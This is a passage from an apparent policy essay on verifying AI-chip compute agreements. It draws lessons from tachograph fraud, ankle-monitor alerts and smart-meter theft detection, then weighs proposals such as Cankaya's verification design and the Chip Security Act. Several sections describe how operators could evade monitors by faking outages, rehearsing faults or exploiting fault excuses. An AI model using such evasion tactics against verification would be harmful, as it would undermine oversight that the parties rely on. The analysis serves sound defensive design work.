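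The European Commission reported in a 2011 paper that the quality of seals varied widely between countries, that some were easy to forge, and that people could buy fake ones online. Some new devices didn't need seals, but many officials didn't know that, so honest operators sometimes sealed them anyway to avoid a fine. These extra seals made real tampering harder to detect.

The workshops may also be dishonest. When digital tachographs arrived, the authorities chose workshops from the network that had serviced the older paper-disc models, and tried to leave out the estimated 30% with a history of fraud. The current regulation requires unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. If a country did the minimum and chose at random, a dishonest workshop would have a 59% chance of going five years without an audit (0.9⁵). Transport firms also pay for their own repairs, so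 the regulation requires countries to prevent conflicts of interest between the firms and the workshops. An inspector of AI chips who relied on repair certificates would face the same problem, particularly if the operator's own staff did the repairs.

### The duty to repair and to fill the gap by hand

A truck with a broken tachograph can stay on the road at first, but the company must have the device repaired, and the driver must keep a record by hand in the meantime. Similar rules apply to lost cards and broken seals.

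| What happens | What the driver or company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The tachograph breaks down | Have an approved workshop repair it, and write down the hours it fails to record, with the driver's name and signature | As soon as circumstances permit, and during the journey if the truck can't return to base within a week |
| The driver's card is lost, stolen or faulty | Apply for a new one, and print and sign the tachograph's records at the start and end of each journey | Apply within 7 days, and normally drive without a card for no more than 15 |
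| Someone has to break a seal to repair the truck | Carry a written statement of when and why, and have a workshop check and recalibrate the tachograph and replace the seal | 7 days |

If the company doesn't repair the tachograph, the authorities can ban the truck from the road without having to show that anyone broke it deliberately. The CTBTO had no comparable rule when Russia's radiation stations stopped sending data.

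A driver under suspicion could falsify the handwritten record, but it still commits the driver to a signed account of particular hours. Drivers must carry manual records for the current day and the previous 56 days, and officials may compare them with other documents. For example, a delivery receipt from Lyon would contradict a driver's claim to have been asleep in Milan at the time. Without the written account, the driver could wait to hear what evidence the officials had before explaining the gap.

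The regulation sets a time limit for repairing each breakdown but doesn't limit how many a truck may have. A company could therefore use repeated faults to evade monitoring, as long as it repaired each one on time. But digital tachographs store repair data, including the identity of the workshop, so an official can at least see that a unit keeps failing.

A driver who falsely reports a card lost is the closest parallel to an operator who falsely declares a chip dead. In 2011 the Commission found that drivers could easily report a card lost or stolen and get more cards from other countries' authorities. A driver with two cards can split a long day between them, so each shows a legal number of hours. Police organisations attributed about 40% of tachograph fraud to card misuse, which also includes borrowing a colleague's card.

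The remedy was to let countries check one another's registers of cards, but this depended on every country taking part reliably. Two countries had not yet connected to the shared messaging system, and Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of the queries. The current regulation requires every country to keep an electronic register and to check it before issuing a card. An agreement on AI chips would similarly need a shared list of dead chips. Otherwise, an operator could report a chip dead in one country and use it in another.

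### How much manipulation officials find

In 2007 and 2008, officials found about 300,000 tachograph offences in nine million roadside checks, or about 3%. British authorities informally reported fraud or manipulation in 10% to 20% of their checks. The Commission warned that officials may pick out trucks that look suspicious, so these figures can't simply be applied to all trucks. But a roadside check can also miss a well-hidden tampering device.

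The Commission tried to allow for this by assuming that 5% of all vehicles broke road transport rules and 2% broke the tachograph rules, which it converted to 180,000 and 45,000 vehicles. These figures are inconsistent, because the first implies a total of 3.6 million vehicles and the second 2.25 million. After more than two decades of compulsory tachographs, the authorities still had only a rough idea of how common manipulation was.

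The European Commission's *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024) contains the latest figures. Officials checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside and the records of about 582,000 drivers at company premises. They found 3.03 million offences, of which 12%, or about 360,000, involved recording equipment. That category includes both faulty tachographs and tachographs that someone had misused or manipulated.

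Malfunctions and manipulation each made up about 6% of the 1.53 million offences found at the roadside. That is about 92,000 cases of misuse or manipulation, or one for every 39 vehicles checked. Two years earlier, malfunctions had made up 9% of roadside offences and manipulation 4%. Fraud may have increased, or officials may have classified the same sort of evidence differently.

A tachograph that breaks and is repaired within the required time is not an offence, so most accidental failures never enter the statistics and nobody has to judge their cause. The equal shares therefore don't mean that half of all tachograph failures are deliberate.

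Checks at company premises found 3.8 offences per 100 working days examined, compared with 2.1 at the roadside. Officials at premises examined an average of 68 working days per driver, and a longer record gives them more chances to notice a contradiction. They may also have chosen companies they already suspected. The European Commission concluded that checks at premises are more efficient.

More detailed logs don't help much unless trained people have the time and equipment to read them. In the EU, the number of officials trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 in 2019–2020 to 17,081 in 2021–2022. Over the same period, the number of devices for reading the records fell from about 13,000 to 8,300.

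### Ankle monitors and the volume of alerts

Courts and parole agencies use ankle monitors to track people who might otherwise be in jail. The device finds its position by satellite and reports it over the mobile phone network. Some systems also have a base unit in the wearer's home. More than 100,000 Americans wore ankle monitors in 2013, according to Newser's *With 100K Ankle Bracelets, Alarms Often Unheard*, which summarises an AP investigation.

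The Massachusetts document *Global Positioning System Monitoring Alerts* defines what triggers each kind of alert. Here are some of its definitions, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Alert | Trigger | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without GPS | 20 minutes of movement in an hour with no satellite signal | Work in a large building |
| Base unit unable to connect | No call for more than 6.5 hours | A telephone fault |
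| Base unit power disconnected | The unit is running on its backup battery | A power cut |
| Base unit tamper | Someone has apparently interfered with the unit | A fall or other accidental damage |

The first rule triggers an alert only when the ankle monitor detects movement but has no satellite signal, so someone asleep in a basement doesn't set it off. The equivalent for an AI server would be missing attestations combined with high power use.

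The rule for a lost connection is much stricter. The base unit calls in every six hours, and a single missed call triggers an alert once it is half an hour overdue. With the same proportion of slack, an AI chip that reports hourly would trigger an alert once a report was five minutes overdue.

Strict rules produce a lot of alerts. Los Angeles County officials said that thousands of alarms a day had "overwhelmed" them, according to Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms*. Flat batteries, blocked signals, loose straps and damaged cases could all set off an alarm. When a monitor went silent for a long time, probation officers could not easily tell whether the wearer had fled or was inside a building that blocked the signal. They ignored or deleted most alarms.

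Some alarms were real, and 80 probationers removed their devices. Even if all 80 had done so in one month, with only 2,000 alarms a day, removals would account for about 1 alarm in 750. Other violations, such as entering a forbidden area, would raise the share of genuine alarms.

In Colorado, 212 parole officers had about 15,000 alerts a month to follow up. If each alert took 20 minutes, they would need 5,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 31 people. That is a large but feasible workload. The harder problem is that alerts arrive unevenly and at all hours, and an officer who has just checked fifty flat batteries may not hurry to the next alert.

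One of Colorado's alerts was genuine. The parolee Evan Ebel tampered with his monitor, and nobody checked the alarm for five days. By then he had killed two people, including the head of the state's Department of Corrections. Caruso and Riccardi (2013), in *AP Impact*, found that some agencies had no clear procedure for handling alerts or didn't always follow the one they had.

An obvious response to such cases is to require officials to act on every alert at once. Under a protocol at Tennessee's Department of Children's Services (DCS), the monitoring unit must investigate and respond immediately to strap tampering, low or dead batteries, lost satellite signals and gaps in messages. Treating a dead battery as urgently as a cut strap makes sense if a person intent on escaping could let the battery run down, but it commits the unit to chasing many ordinary faults.

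### When the wearer has to explain the fault

Immediate action can also punish people for faulty equipment. In Wisconsin Watch's *GPS problems and solutions* (2013), thirteen offenders in Wisconsin said that false alerts had repeatedly put them in jail. The state's Department of Corrections said the system was reliable but acknowledged that nobody had audited its performance.

A later Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism review of the department's records, published in Urban Milwaukee, supports part of the offenders' account. The monitoring centre lost its mobile connection with 895 offenders a total of 56,853 times, or about 64 times each. Lost satellite signals caused another 32,766 alerts, about half of them serious enough to investigate. Staff asked for technical help with the devices 135 times, including 93 times for charging or battery trouble and 14 times for false tamper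 alerts.

The centre issued 52 arrest warrants, and in 13 of these cases the offender's equipment was having technical problems around the same time. Some of this overlap could be coincidence. If all of these counts cover the same period and each of the 135 requests concerned a different person, at most 15% of the offenders had a recorded problem at any point in the period. We would then expect at most about 8 of the 52 warrants to involve such an offender by chance. The actual number was 13, and it includes only problems around the time of the warrant, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

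Faulty equipment therefore probably led to some of the warrants. But not all 13 were necessarily wrongful, because a person who damages a monitor also causes a technical problem. The records would look much the same whether the equipment failed on its own or someone damaged it.

The wearer has to show that a signal failed for innocent reasons but is badly placed to do so. The agency chooses the equipment, receives the data and decides whether to order an arrest. With AI chips, the operator would have the hardware, the repair logs and the engineers, so it would be fairer to expect an explanation from the operator. But if the inspector's receiving system failed, the operator would be in the wearer's position, and the inspector would have to give the operator access to that system's records.

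### Smart meters and the transformer's total

A smart meter measures a customer's electricity use, typically every 15 to 60 minutes, and sends the readings to the utility. Some customers steal electricity by altering the meter or running a wire around it. Utilities look for both by checking warning signals from the meter and adding up the readings.

Many meters have a switch that detects when someone opens the cover and a sensor that detects strong magnetic fields, since magnets can disturb some meters. Either can send an alert when nobody has tampered with the meter, for example because a technician opened the cover for a repair, the switch is worn, or a large motor is nearby. The alert doesn't identify who or what caused it, so the utility usually has to check its work orders and then send someone to look.

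When the power fails, many meters send a short message called a "last gasp", which helps the utility work out why they went silent. A capacitor or battery stores just enough energy to send it. If meters along a whole street send last gasps, the supply has probably failed. If one meter sends one while the neighbours still have power, an electrician may have switched off the supply, or someone may have disconnected the meter. A meter that goes silent without a last gasp may have only a communication fault, or its message may have been lost, as some are when thousands of meters transmit at once in a large power cut.

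None of these signals helps if a thief connects a wire before the meter and never touches it. To catch that, the utility can put its own meter on the transformer that supplies the neighbourhood, and compare:

unexplained electricity = transformer's total − sum of customers' readings − expected losses in the cables

Suppose a transformer delivers 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a day, the customers' meters add up to 900, and the cables should lose about 30. That leaves about 70 kilowatt-hours unexplained. The utility doesn't know which customer is responsible, but it can look for one whose recorded use fell when the shortfall began.

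This comparison can also produce errors. If the utility's records put a house on the wrong transformer, the house's consumption will be missing from one transformer's total and wrongly added to another's. Unmetered street lights can also cause a shortfall without any theft, as can a meter that has stopped reporting and whose use the utility must estimate. These errors are easier to correct than a false tamper alert, because the utility can check its maps and wiring without accusing anyone.

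The comparison is most useful when combined with the meters' own warnings. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 customers, 100 are stealing electricity. The meters of 60% of the thieves and 2% of the honest customers send warnings. Of all customers, 10% are on transformers with a shortfall, including 80 of the thieves.

| Houses the utility visits | Visits | Thieves found | Share of visits that find theft |
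|---|---|---|---|
| Every house with a warning | 258 | 60 | 23% |
| Houses with a warning and a shortfall at the transformer | 66 | 48 | 72% |

Requiring a shortfall as well cuts visits by about three-quarters and misses only 12 of the 60 thieves that the warnings alone would have found. Real success rates depend on how common theft is and how good the utility's records are, so one company's rate may not apply to another. But a utility can measure its own rate, because a visit often shows whether someone has altered or bypassed the meter.

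### Three ways to handle an unexplained signal

The main rule for each device deals with a different part of the problem.

| Rule | What an honest fault leads to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to repair (tachographs) | A repair bill and some paperwork | The driver writes the substitute record |
| Immediate response to every alert (ankle monitors) | An investigation and sometimes an arrest | False alarms use up the time needed for real ones |
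| Comparison with an independent total (smart meters) | Usually nothing, if the total still balances | A shortfall doesn't identify the person responsible |

The duty to repair is the easiest to apply to AI chips, because it limits the length of each gap without requiring anyone to prove its cause. The time limit would have to suit the hardware. At the example site, about seven servers a day would exceed a one-week limit. An operator waiting for parts would need a way to get an extension, perhaps by letting the inspector seal the server.

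An immediate response is worth the effort when a delay could be disastrous, as it was in Colorado. Nobody can do much with one server in a few hours, so if its attestations stop, an inspector could reasonably wait before investigating. Losing attestations from a whole hall of servers would justify a call to the operator the same day.

An independent total would be the most valuable of the three, but also the hardest to reproduce. The utility can subtract the customers' readings from the transformer's total because both measure electricity. A chip's attestation contains no power reading. To do the same subtraction for a row of servers, the inspector would need a power meter on the whole row and trustworthy power readings from every server that was still reporting.

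## What proposals for AI chips would do after a gap

European law sets out what a truck driver must do when a tachograph breaks. No AI agreement has comparable rules yet, but researchers and US lawmakers have proposed parts of them.

### Failed checks without a known cause

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival states could check each other's AI data centres. The design relies on network taps rather than chip attestations, because Cankaya thinks rival governments are unlikely to trust commercial hardware makers. The taps record the traffic in and out of groups of AI servers. The operator keeps the traffic, and the inspector receives only hashes of it. The inspector can later pick hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching records into an isolated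 set of computers inside the data centre, which repeat the computation and check whether the states' agreement allowed it.

An inspector can't tell from a failed check alone what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A hash mismatch might come from attempted evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or an error in how the checking software handled an unusual case. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every bug as a violation, but the operator would have less reason to fear detection if it could blame any anomaly on a malfunction. Baker and colleagues also list ambiguous findings and attribution among the broader challenges for verification, though they think these may be manageable.

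Cankaya distinguishes three ways for a check to fail. The innocent causes in this table are examples.

| What goes wrong | Possible innocent cause | Response in Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's stored record is missing or doesn't match its hash | A failed disk | The operator fails the check outright |
| Repeating the computation gives a different result | The operator recorded the wrong batch size | Investigation |
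| The two sides' checking computers disagree | A bug in one of them | No result leaves the data centre, and an investigation begins |

The first response is strict but fair, because the operator can protect itself by keeping copies. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being lost, all three of three copies would be lost once in a million cases. Copies can't protect an operator from missing attestations, because a dead server never produced a report to copy. Cankaya expects the inspector to notice if the taps stop sending hashes, but none of the three responses covers that case.

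To deal with the attribution problem, Cankaya wants engineers to test the system and learn which false positives are typical and where they come from. The design's own sampling formula shows why this matters. If a share p of the records is false, and the inspector checks n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000. But this calculation assumes that honest records always pass. If one honest record in 1,000 failed for technical reasons, an honest operator would also have a 95% chance of at least one failure. A single failure would then not prove falsification, so the inspector would have to count failures. An honest operator would average three per audit and the dishonest one about six. An inspector who made an accusation at six or more failures would catch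 the dishonest operator 55% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest one 8% of the time. The inspector couldn't choose a sensible threshold without tests to establish the honest failure rate.

Cankaya also wants both sides to agree beforehand on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage of an investigation, until the anomaly can be reliably attributed to technical error or malice. Cankaya doesn't define the stages, and treats the meaning of "investigation" as a partly political question outside the draft's scope. Instead, Cankaya asks readers what procedure would satisfy both parties and what they could borrow from nuclear and other weapons inspections.

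### A budget for faults

Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a tolerable rate of faults. This mainly protects the operator from a dishonest inspector, rather than allowing for missing reports.

The inspector trusts one of the checking computers, which handles the operator's confidential data. A result can leave only if the computers agree on it, so the inspector's computer could block a result by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The inspector outside would learn one bit of information from the missing result. For example, someone could program the computer to fail whenever the training data contained a particular phrase. Twenty such faults could identify one item in a list of about a million. Once faults exceeded the agreed rate, the operator would have grounds for suspicion.

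Cankaya doesn't suggest a rate or say how much leakage from faults and retries, if any, is acceptable. An inspector could adapt the idea to gaps by setting a budget of missing chip-hours, but that budget would protect the inspector from the operator.

### Why a ready excuse weakens deterrence

Perfect security is probably impossible against a government with expert hackers, but Cankaya argues that an agreement doesn't need it. Its members would want any cheating to stay secret, which makes them what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call "covert adversaries". Such an adversary has no reason to cheat if:

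chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Unlike an open attacker, who can try again after every failure, a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, so the inspector can deter cheating by checking a small random sample.

Suppose an operator would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if exposed, and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected loss is 50, so cheating isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the inspector detects the anomaly just as often but accepts "it was a hardware fault" nine times out of ten. The expected loss falls to 5, and cheating becomes worthwhile. Better sensors wouldn't solve this, because even if the inspector detected every anomaly, the expected loss would only rise to 10, which equals the gain. To deter cheating, the inspector would have to get better at telling faults from evasion.

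False accusations weaken deterrence as well, because an operator compares the risk of cheating with the risk of staying honest:

(chance of punishment if cheating − chance of punishment if honest) × cost > gain

If the inspector punished 50% of cheats and 45% of honest operators, the left side would again be only 5, so a harsh inspector who can't tell them apart deters cheating no better than a lenient one.

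An excuse also lets a covert adversary try more than once. If the inspector had a 90% chance of believing each excuse, independently of the others, the operator would have a 35% chance of getting away with ten. A real inspector would become more suspicious after the first few, but the operator could rehearse faults on spare servers until they looked ordinary. Cankaya points out that attackers can similarly practise on replicas of the monitoring equipment.

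The operator would also choose which kind of anomaly to cause. Baker and colleagues note that a rational evader targets the part of a verification system least likely to catch it. If inspectors investigate bad signatures but accept gaps, an evader will cause gaps.

### Leads from chips that answer, and from chips that don't

Officials who enforce US export controls need to answer the simpler question of whether a chip has left the country where it should be. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed ways to answer it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends sending chips regular "pings" and following up leads with physical inspections.

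A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its signed identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives half a millisecond after the server sends the signal, the chip is at most 50 kilometres away. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

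A slow reply is ambiguous, just as a missing attestation is. If a busy network added 20 milliseconds, the limit on the chip's distance from the landmark would grow to about 2,050 kilometres. For a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, that would include part of southern China. The inspector can usually settle this by trying again, because congestion passes and only the shortest delay counts. If the chip never replies, the inspector can't set any limit on its distance.

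CSET would make one body responsible for reporting any chip outside its intended location, even if the chip has changed hands several times. Candidates are the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. This duty is hard to apply to a chip whose attestations are missing, because nobody knows whether the chip is outside its intended location. The natural solution would be to send someone to check on the chip after a prolonged gap. Finding it in its rack would largely resolve the export control concern, but would not establish compliance with an AI agreement.

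CSET thinks the cost of location checks is manageable but not trivial, and warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS requires a particular one. It also wants an independent third party, certified by BIS, to run the landmarks and reporting servers so that nobody with a stake in the result controls them.

### The Chip Security Act

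Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act, the US bill on location checks, in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The versions differ in how they would treat a chip that doesn't respond:

| Version | What would trigger a report to the Commerce Department | Status of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place | Required |
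| March 2026 | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time for checks or repairs | The Commerce Department's rule must include it |
| June 2026 | The same | The rule may include it |

According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the 2025 reporting trigger required credible information about a chip's location. A missing attestation alone wouldn't have met it, because it doesn't show where the chip is. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, presented the trigger as a safeguard against surveillance, since companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

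The March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), reverses this. Companies would eventually have to report a chip that nobody can locate, even without any sign of wrongdoing. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the tracking mechanism. The June text (House Rules Committee, 2026) keeps the new trigger for reporting but makes the duty optional. Under either version, the Commerce Department would have a year to write the rule, and the time it allowed for repairs would largely determine how many ordinary breakdowns companies had to report.

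The Act is now close to passing. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The final text had not been released by December 4, so it was unclear whether the duty to report silent chips would be compulsory, optional or absent. Beijing denounced the chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Unlike an agreement to put inspectors in Chinese data centres, the Act doesn't need China's consent.

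Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later it decided to require its own tracking software at overseas cloud companies, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

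Pinging doesn't seem prohibitively expensive either. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be enough, at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, not including the cost of inspectors.

A more serious objection is that location alone may not reveal much. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A prompt reply to a ping would look the same in both cases.

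The March text would make "periodic" inspections one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The same applies after a gap, since an operator who knows the inspection date can put the server back in order beforehand.

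Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. If operators had to renew these licences regularly, a chip that stopped sending attestations would stop being useful to them, at least on networks that enforced the rule, and nobody would need to determine why it had stopped. But a fault in the licensing system could shut down honest data centres.

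### Who should have to explain a gap

The simplest rule for an AI agreement would be to presume a fault until someone shows tampering. At the example site, which has 29 ordinary outages a day, it would nearly always be right. The inspector wouldn't waste time on broken power supplies, and a government wouldn't face accusations because of a bad driver update. The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act came close to this rule.

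When a gap is wrongly presumed to be a fault, the other members of the agreement bear the risk, because they don't know about the hidden computing. At the example site, chips with missing attestations could perform at most 1.45 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year. That may be acceptable if the agreement is meant to prevent much larger training runs, but it might not be if repairs took a month or there were many more sites.

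A dishonest operator would try to leave nothing for the inspector to find. The rule rewards bad record-keeping, because complete records can expose an operator that would have been safe if its logs had vanished in a crash. A dishonest inspector gains much less, because a gap gives no right of access. The inspector could still fabricate evidence, perhaps by damaging a chip during an examination, so both sides should watch any examination.

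The opposite rule presumes a breach until the operator explains the gap. The best argument for this rule is that the operator can collect evidence far more easily than the inspector can. An operator that expects to have to explain every gap will install power meters, keep copies of its records elsewhere and repair servers quickly. The operator also can't benefit from destroying evidence.

This rule would penalize honest operators for outages they can't explain. Even if the example site's operator could document 95% of its outages, about 525 a year would remain unexplained, and each would count as a breach. The strict exclusion rules for networks of small devices are even harsher, because they give the owner no chance to explain.

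A dishonest operator would prepare its explanations in advance, so a fake outage could easily be better documented than a real one, which a tired technician may have handled overnight. The inspector would have to test explanations against evidence that the operator can't write itself, such as readings from sealed power meters.

This rule is also the most useful to an inspector who wants the operator's secrets. A full explanation of why a server stopped could reveal what it was running, for whom, and how the cluster is wired. A dishonest inspector could discard attestations on arrival, then declare a gap and demand the logs, or could reject every explanation. Requiring the inspector to return a signed receipt within minutes of each attestation would help, because the operator would quickly know when an attestation had gone missing and could resend it. If receipts repeatedly failed to arrive,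 each side could still blame the other, which is a good reason to have a third party run the receiving servers, as CSET recommends for location checks.

### Responding in steps

In a graded response, the inspector asks for a little information about every gap and much more about the few that last. This avoids presuming guilt or innocence at the start. Cankaya's escalating disclosure and CSET's use of inspections to follow up leads both take this approach.

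Here is a possible schedule for the example site, with the same spread of repair times as before.

| Time silent | What happens | Honest servers that reach this step |
|---|---|---|
| One missed report | The operator names a suspected cause and sends power readings | 29 a day |
| 3 days | The inspector seals the server, and technicians give notice before opening it | 16 a day |
| 2 weeks | The inspector examines the server and its chips | 2 a day |
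| 30 days | The operator surrenders the chips, or they count as missing | 2 a month |

Honest operators and the other members of the agreement share the burden of errors more evenly. Honest operators have to send readings and accept seals, but only about one outage in 16 leads to an examination. The other members still risk some hidden computing before the seal goes on. With reliable seals from the third day, the most computing that silent chips could do would fall from the equivalent of 1,150 chips working all year to about 520.

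An operator could try to keep every false outage just short of three days. To have 144 servers secretly working at any moment, it would then need about 48 outages a day, even if nothing at the site actually broke. An inspector who expected 29 would notice the excess within days. The steps and the outage count therefore work better together than separately.

Delay is a bigger weakness. Pakistan and the IAEA negotiated for about a year over better monitoring at Karachi, and Iran kept new cameras out of the Karaj workshop for months. An operator could dispute each step in the same way while its chips kept working. The steps should therefore begin automatically when the deadline passes, and the operator should object afterwards.

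A dishonest inspector would want to reach the third step as often as possible, because it gives physical access. The agreement could cap the number of examinations each year and allow more only after positive evidence, such as a broken seal. The cap would have to allow for months with many faults, or a faulty driver could use it up. The agreement should also pause deadlines while the inspector's own receiving system is down.

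Cankaya wants every investigation to end in a finding of error or malice, but the cause of a gap may never become clear if a server froze and its logs were lost. The agreement could handle these cases with the budget of missing chip-hours. The example site loses about 828,000 chip-hours in an average 30-day month. If the budget were 950,000 and one month's total were a million, the operator would have to switch off and seal 69 chips for the next month to offset the extra 50,000 chip-hours.

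An honest operator would lose less than 0.1% of the site's capacity this way, and nobody would have to accuse it of anything. A dishonest operator would lose as much computing as it had gained above the budget. That would work well if the agreement limits the total amount of computing, but badly if it bans a particular kind of training, because the operator could trade 50,000 hours of permitted work for 50,000 hours of forbidden work. To enforce such a ban, the inspector would have to set the budget too low for the forbidden training and seal silent servers much sooner than the third day.
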